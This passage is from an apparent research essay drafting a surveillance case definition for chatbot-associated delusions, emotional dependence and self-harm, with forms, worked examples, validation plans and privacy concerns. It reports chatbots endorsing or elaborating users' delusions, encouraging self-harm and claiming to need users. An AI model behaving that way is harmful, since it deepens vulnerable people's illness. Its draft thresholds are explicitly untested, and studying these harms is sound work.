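The network deliberately avoided the words "definite", "probable" and "possible", because a "probable seizure after vaccination" could mean that the baby probably had a seizure or that the vaccine probably caused it. Some later users have brought the words back. *Multisystem Inflammatory Syndrome in Children Following COVID-19 Vaccination*, which applied a Brighton definition to unverified reports in an American database, calls the three levels definitive, probable and possible. People could easily confuse the same two meanings in a "probable case" of chatbot-linked delusions.

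Researchers can adapt the method to new conditions. *Establishing a Multicenter Active Adverse Events Following Immunization Sentinel Surveillance Network* describes how a network of 22 Indian hospitals used it to define its comparison conditions. But Brighton definitions read like journal articles, and *The Logic of Surveillance Guidelines* points out that this makes them hard for clinicians to check against a patient's symptoms and for programmers to automate. Brighton Collaboration's *Case Definition Companion Guides* partly address this by adding standard forms and glossaries. Researchers defining chatbot harms should write the definition as a form from the start.

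### A draft for delusions

The draft definition below is an untested illustration, and its time limits are starting points for discussion. Like CDC's vaping definition, it is meant for counting cases, not diagnosing patients.

**ILLUSTRATION ONLY: Chatbot-associated delusional episode, version 0.1, December 2026**

| Field | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Population | People living in the area the count covers, whose delusion began or got worse on or after 1 January 2027 |
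| Exposure | The person discussed the subject of the belief with a generative AI chatbot, by text or voice. Any product counts. |
| Time window | At least one such conversation took place in the 90 days before the delusion began or got worse |
| Clinical features | The person holds a false belief despite clear evidence against it, and the belief is not usual in their community. It has lasted at least 24 hours. It distresses them or changes what they do. |
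| Not enough alone | A belief that AI is conscious; fiction or roleplay; a mistake that the person drops when corrected |
| Other causes to check | Drugs, alcohol and medicines; infection or other physical illness; lost sleep; a mood disorder; earlier psychosis; recent trauma or bereavement. Mark each as present, absent or not checked. None of them excludes a case. |
| Suspected | A transcript, a news report or an account from the user or someone who knows them suggests that the person meets the criteria |
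| Probable | A clinician has examined the person and found a delusion that meets the criteria, and the person, a relative or the medical notes report the chatbot use |
| Confirmed | As for probable, but the clinician used a structured interview, someone has checked the exposure against a chat log, and no other cause is marked "not checked" |
| Insufficient information | Nobody can tell from the report whether the person meets the criteria. Keep the report and count it separately. |
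| Severity at the worst point | Mild: distress only. Moderate: work, relationships or self-care suffer. Severe: emergency care, hospital admission, arrest or serious danger. Fatal: the person died during the episode. |
| Unit of count | One episode in one person. Publish the number of people as well. |
| Repeat events | A new episode counts only if the person had returned to their usual state for at least 30 days |
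| Chatbot's behaviour (separate field) | Introduced the belief, endorsed it, added to it, ignored it, challenged it, suggested help, or unknown. Mark all that apply and give the source. |
| Causal grade (separate field) | Not assessed, weak, moderate or strong, with the method and date |

The exposure rule doesn't specify a product or a number of hours, so investigators can still look for chatbots and habits that the cases share. It requires a conversation about the subject of the belief because "any chatbot use" would now exclude very few people. Many coincidental cases would still meet the rule. Roughly 320,000 ChatGPT users would develop psychosis each year even without the chatbot, and if a quarter of them discussed their beliefs with it, up to 80,000 of these episodes a year could fit the draft definition.

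Counting only people whose chatbot endorsed the belief would remove most of those coincidences, but it would also build the suspected cause into the definition, which CDC's textbook warns against. If researchers instead record endorsement in a separate field, they can check whether people whose chatbot agreed with them became more seriously ill than people whose chatbot objected.

The 90-day window comes from the vaping definition. A shorter window would be stricter, but few people can date the start of a delusion to a particular week.

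A case still counts if it has other causes, because excluding such cases would leave out many of the people most at risk. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* lists drug use, disrupted sleep, trauma and social isolation among the established risk factors for psychosis. Several patients in the published case reports had taken drugs or lost sleep before they became ill. An assessor would consider these causes when giving the causal grade.

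The level and the grade can therefore differ. Shah and Morrin's patient had taken psychedelic mushrooms and other drugs before his long conversations with GPT-4o. His doctors examined him, read his chat log and knew about the drugs, so he would be a confirmed case if they had also used a structured interview. The causal grade would still be weak, because they thought the drugs were the more likely cause of his mania.

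The woman who believed she was in contact with her dead brother provides a test of the rule for repeat events. She recovered and then relapsed about three months later. The draft would count two episodes in one person if she had been well for at least 30 days in between and had discussed her brother with ChatGPT again. The entries for the chatbot's behaviour would differ, because her psychiatrists thought the second episode developed largely without ChatGPT's encouragement.

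### The four invented people again

Suppose person A has no psychiatric history, believes that a chatbot is conscious and loves them, and has broken off an engagement because of this belief. Person B has schizophrenia, and their fear of persecution grew stronger after a chatbot agreed with it. Person C believes that an AI controls them but has never used a chatbot. Person D is isolated and depends on a chatbot for company but has no delusion.

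| Person | Result | Chatbot's behaviour | Causal grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Suspected | Unknown until someone reads the conversations | Not assessed |
| B | Probable | Endorsed the belief | Moderate at most, because schizophrenia often gets worse without a chatbot |
| C | Not a case | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| D | Not a case of this harm | Recorded under emotional dependence | Not applicable |

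A count based on this draft would report one suspected and one probable episode. A could become a probable case after seeing a psychiatrist. B could become a confirmed case if the psychiatrist used a structured interview, read the chat log and checked for drugs and other causes.

C is "not a case" only because we know C has never used a chatbot. If C's medical notes didn't mention chatbots, the right classification would be "insufficient information". Bergson and colleagues classed 28 patients as having delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Most of them would probably also be "insufficient information" until someone asked them whether they had used a chatbot.

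### Emotional dependence and self-harm

Other harms need their own definitions, but the form can stay much the same. In brief, again only as an illustration:

| Field | Emotional dependence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Uses a chatbot for company or comfort on most days for at least three months | Discussed suicide or self-harm with a chatbot in the 30 days before the act |
| Required features | Has tried and failed to cut down, and has lost sleep, work or relationships as a result of the use | Deliberately injured or poisoned themselves, whatever the intention |
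| Other causes to check | Earlier loneliness, depression or social anxiety; bereavement | Earlier self-harm; depression; drugs or alcohol; a recent loss |
| Suspected | Transcript, questionnaire or relative's account | Transcript, news report or relative's account |
| Probable | Clinician's interview | Medical record of the injury or official record of the death, with reported chatbot use |
| Confirmed | Interview, usage records and an account from someone who knows the person | Medical or official record, plus the chat log |
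| Unit of count | One person per calendar year | One act |
| Repeat events | Counts again the next year if the person still meets the criteria | Acts more than 24 hours apart count separately |
| Chatbot's behaviour | Discouraged or encouraged contact with other people; claimed to need the user | Encouraged or discouraged the act; discussed methods; suggested help |

Dependence usually develops too gradually for anyone to date its start, so it makes more sense to count the people affected in a year than new episodes. Someone would be a suspected case if they had tried to cut down on using a chatbot and had lost sleep or friends because of it. An isolated person who simply enjoys talking to a chatbot would not be counted.

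Self-harm is easier to define because it is an event, and hospitals and coroners already record many such events. The definition leaves out suicidal thoughts and plans, which need a separate count. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users showing signs of suicidal planning or intent would belong in that count.

### How three organisations would apply it

A psychiatric clinic can reach any level of certainty. Staff would ask every new patient about chatbots and record both "yes" and "no" answers, which would give the clinic a proper denominator. If 1,000 patients answered and 20 had a probable episode, the clinic could report a rate of 2% among patients who were asked. The Danish and Vanderbilt researchers couldn't calculate this because most of the notes contained nothing about chatbots. Confirming a case takes much longer, so a busy clinic might do it only for a random sample.

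Editors of an incident database could usually classify a case only as "suspected", because they rely on news stories. They could record a probable case if a story quoted medical records or a clinician who had examined the person. They would also have to count entries separately from people. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) treats the Danish study of 54,000 patients as a single incident. Under the draft definition, an editor would mark that entry as a research summary with no individually assessed cases, and could note that 11 of the patients had worsening delusions.

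Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The draft counts each person's episode separately, so a faulty update that affected 50 people would produce 50 episodes, all labelled with that update. The AI Incident Database uses the category "variants" for incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known case. Grouping them helps engineers, but someone counting only the main entries could miss the other 49 people.

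A company's safety team that sees only transcripts could never classify a case as more than "suspected". Transcripts are the best evidence of what the chatbot did, but the team can't examine the user, ask a relative or test for drugs. If a user writes that their psychiatrist has diagnosed a delusion, the team can't check whether this is true or part of a novel. The company also counts accounts, so a person with two accounts could be counted twice.

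The company could learn more by inviting a sample of users to speak to an independent clinician, who would record the results without identifying the users to the company. Even then, nobody should add the company's total to the clinic's and the database's, because the same person could be in all three.

### Testing the definition

Researchers would first check whether different people apply the definition the same way. Two trained raters would independently code about 300 records, including many near misses, such as roleplay, unusual religious beliefs and physics theories that someone is enthusiastic about but willing to revise. The researchers would then calculate kappa for each field and for the final level.

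The fields for the chatbot's behaviour may need the most work. When Morrin and colleagues had pairs of raters code reports from users and relatives, agreement (kappa) was 0.52 on whether the chatbot had validated a belief, 0.45 on whether it had challenged one, and 0.44 on whether it had encouraged harm. Agreement on recovery was lower, at 0.35. Chat logs might improve agreement about the chatbot, but raters would still need examples that distinguish "ignored" from "endorsed". If agreement were too low, the researchers would rewrite the field and test it on new records, because the raters would remember the old ones.

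Next, researchers would compare the draft's results with a reference standard. Clinicians who didn't know the draft's classifications would interview each person, read their medical records and chat logs and, with permission, speak to a relative. A panel would then decide whether a delusional episode had taken place. Augustin and colleagues note that published cases usually include no structured psychiatric assessment or follow-up, so it is often unclear whether the person had a new illness, a worsening of an old one or a belief that fell short of a delusion.

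Suppose a register holds 1,000 suspected episodes, 300 probable and 50 confirmed. The panel checks a random sample from each level and finds that 30% of the suspected episodes, 80% of the probable and 96% of the confirmed were real. About 588 of the register's 1,350 entries would then be real episodes (300 + 240 + 48). Publishing only the 50 confirmed cases would greatly undercount them.

This would not show how many episodes the register had missed. To estimate that, the panel could assess every new patient at an early psychosis clinic, whether or not their notes mentioned a chatbot. If it found 30 episodes and the clinic had recorded 18 of them, the clinic's sensitivity would be 60%. The estimate would apply only to people who reach such a clinic. People who are still deluded may refuse an interview, so the panel should report how many refused and what their records suggested.

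Brighton's researchers had a similar difficulty with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. They tested the lower levels of their definition against cases doctors had confirmed by scan, surgery or autopsy, but had nothing better to test the top level against. For delusions, even the panel's verdict would be a judgement. Two panels could assess some of the same people to see how often they disagreed.

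Every published count should come with the error rates for its level and source. A detector's error rates on a company's transcripts don't measure how accurately a clinic takes a history.

### Changing the definition without losing the trend

The first version will need correcting. CDC labeled its vaping definition "subject to change", and the Brighton Collaboration planned to reconsider its definitions every three to five years. Chatbots change faster than vaccines, so an annual review would be more sensible. A correction to the wording could take the draft from version 1.0 to 1.1, and a change in who counts as a case would make it version 2.0.

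When a new version of the definition came out, the register would apply both the old and new versions to the same year. Suppose the register counts 400 episodes in 2027 under version 1. In 2028 it counts 440 under version 1 and 300 under a stricter version 2. Comparing 400 with 300 would show a fall of 25%, but the count under version 1 rose by 10%. The register should also recount 2027 under version 2, so that the new series can be compared with an earlier year.

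Recounting is possible only if the register has kept enough detail. If version 2 shortened the exposure window from 90 days to 30 and the register had stored only "yes" for exposure, researchers could not tell which old cases still qualified. The register needs to store the number of days between the last relevant conversation and the start of the episode. If a language model coded the cases, the register should also record the model's version and instructions.

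### Is it too early?

Au Yeung and colleagues warn against defining a disease from anecdotes too soon. A panel that met now would know much more about the dramatic cases that reached journalists and hospitals than about ordinary ones. It might agree on criteria that describe those patients well but exclude everyone else, and later studies that used them would include only similar patients.

A numbered surveillance definition avoids some of this danger because it doesn't claim to identify a new disease. But researchers who have spent three years collecting data under version 1 won't want to abandon it. One safeguard would be to keep the rejected reports and have clinicians read a random sample each year. If many described, say, mania without delusions, the panel could write a separate definition for it.

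Waiting also has a drawback, because hospitals, companies and databases will keep publishing figures, each using its own definition. A mediocre shared definition with known errors would be easier to correct than several separate ones whose errors nobody has measured.

### Who gets to choose the criteria?

A company could make its product look safe by insisting on narrow criteria, such as a hospital admission and proof that the chatbot was the only cause. The draft definition would make this easier, because a safety team that sees only transcripts can't confirm a case, so its company could truthfully announce that it had found no confirmed cases. Regulators should therefore require companies to publish their suspected cases and say how many of them an independent clinician has followed up.

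Keeping companies off the panel would not remove every conflict of interest. Two of the researchers on the Morrin study declare unrelated mental health research funding from OpenAI, which they say had no role in the study. Campaigners may have the opposite interest and prefer broad criteria, and several campaigning organisations helped to found the AI Psychological Research Coalition, according to SmarterArticles. A panel could include experts with industry or campaign ties if it published their interests and anonymised votes. It could also publish how many cases each rejected option would have produced, so that outsiders could see whether a disputed criterion changed the total by 2% or by half.

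### Privacy

A completed form would record psychiatric history and drug use, and perhaps include passages from a chat log. Those passages may also describe friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. German and colleagues advise anyone evaluating a surveillance system to ask what protects patients' privacy and what rules govern the release of data.

The Human Line Project removed identifying details from its reports before giving them to Morrin and colleagues, who received no contact information. This helped protect the people who had written in, but it also meant that the researchers could not verify a diagnosis or follow up with anyone.

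A register could keep only the coded fields and leave the logs with the clinic or the patient. It could store intervals, such as "12 days", instead of calendar dates and still allow most recounts. If each case had a code that only the clinic could link to a name, the register's staff could remove duplicates and request follow-up. Patients should also be able to share only selected conversations, though the form would then have to record that the log was incomplete.

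### Whose idea of a delusion?

Whether a belief is a delusion depends partly on what others in the person's community believe. Suppose a man grew up where people commonly ask their dead relatives for advice, and he now asks a chatbot to pass on messages from his dead grandmother. A rater from elsewhere might call this a delusion. His family might see nothing strange in it, or might be alarmed because he has stopped eating on her instructions. A rater who doesn't know the community should consult someone who does, and the form should record who made the judgement.

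Online groups make this harder, because someone may join a forum where everybody believes that a chatbot has awakened, and could then say that the belief is normal in their community. One possible rule is to count only communities the person belonged to before the belief began. That would stop a newly joined forum from automatically ruling out a case, but it might be unfair to sincere religious converts. The draft's requirement for distress or a change in behaviour wouldn't solve this problem either, because converts often change how they live.

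The existing evidence comes mostly from North America, which accounted for 127 of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed. Three came from Asia and one from Africa. Vaccine researchers have already had to check whether their definitions work outside rich countries. *Applicability of selected Brighton Collaboration case definitions in low-resource settings* tested several of them in Addis Ababa. A chatbot definition would need similar tests in different countries and languages, with separate error rates for each. Without these tests, a higher count in one country might only mean that raters there considered more beliefs strange.
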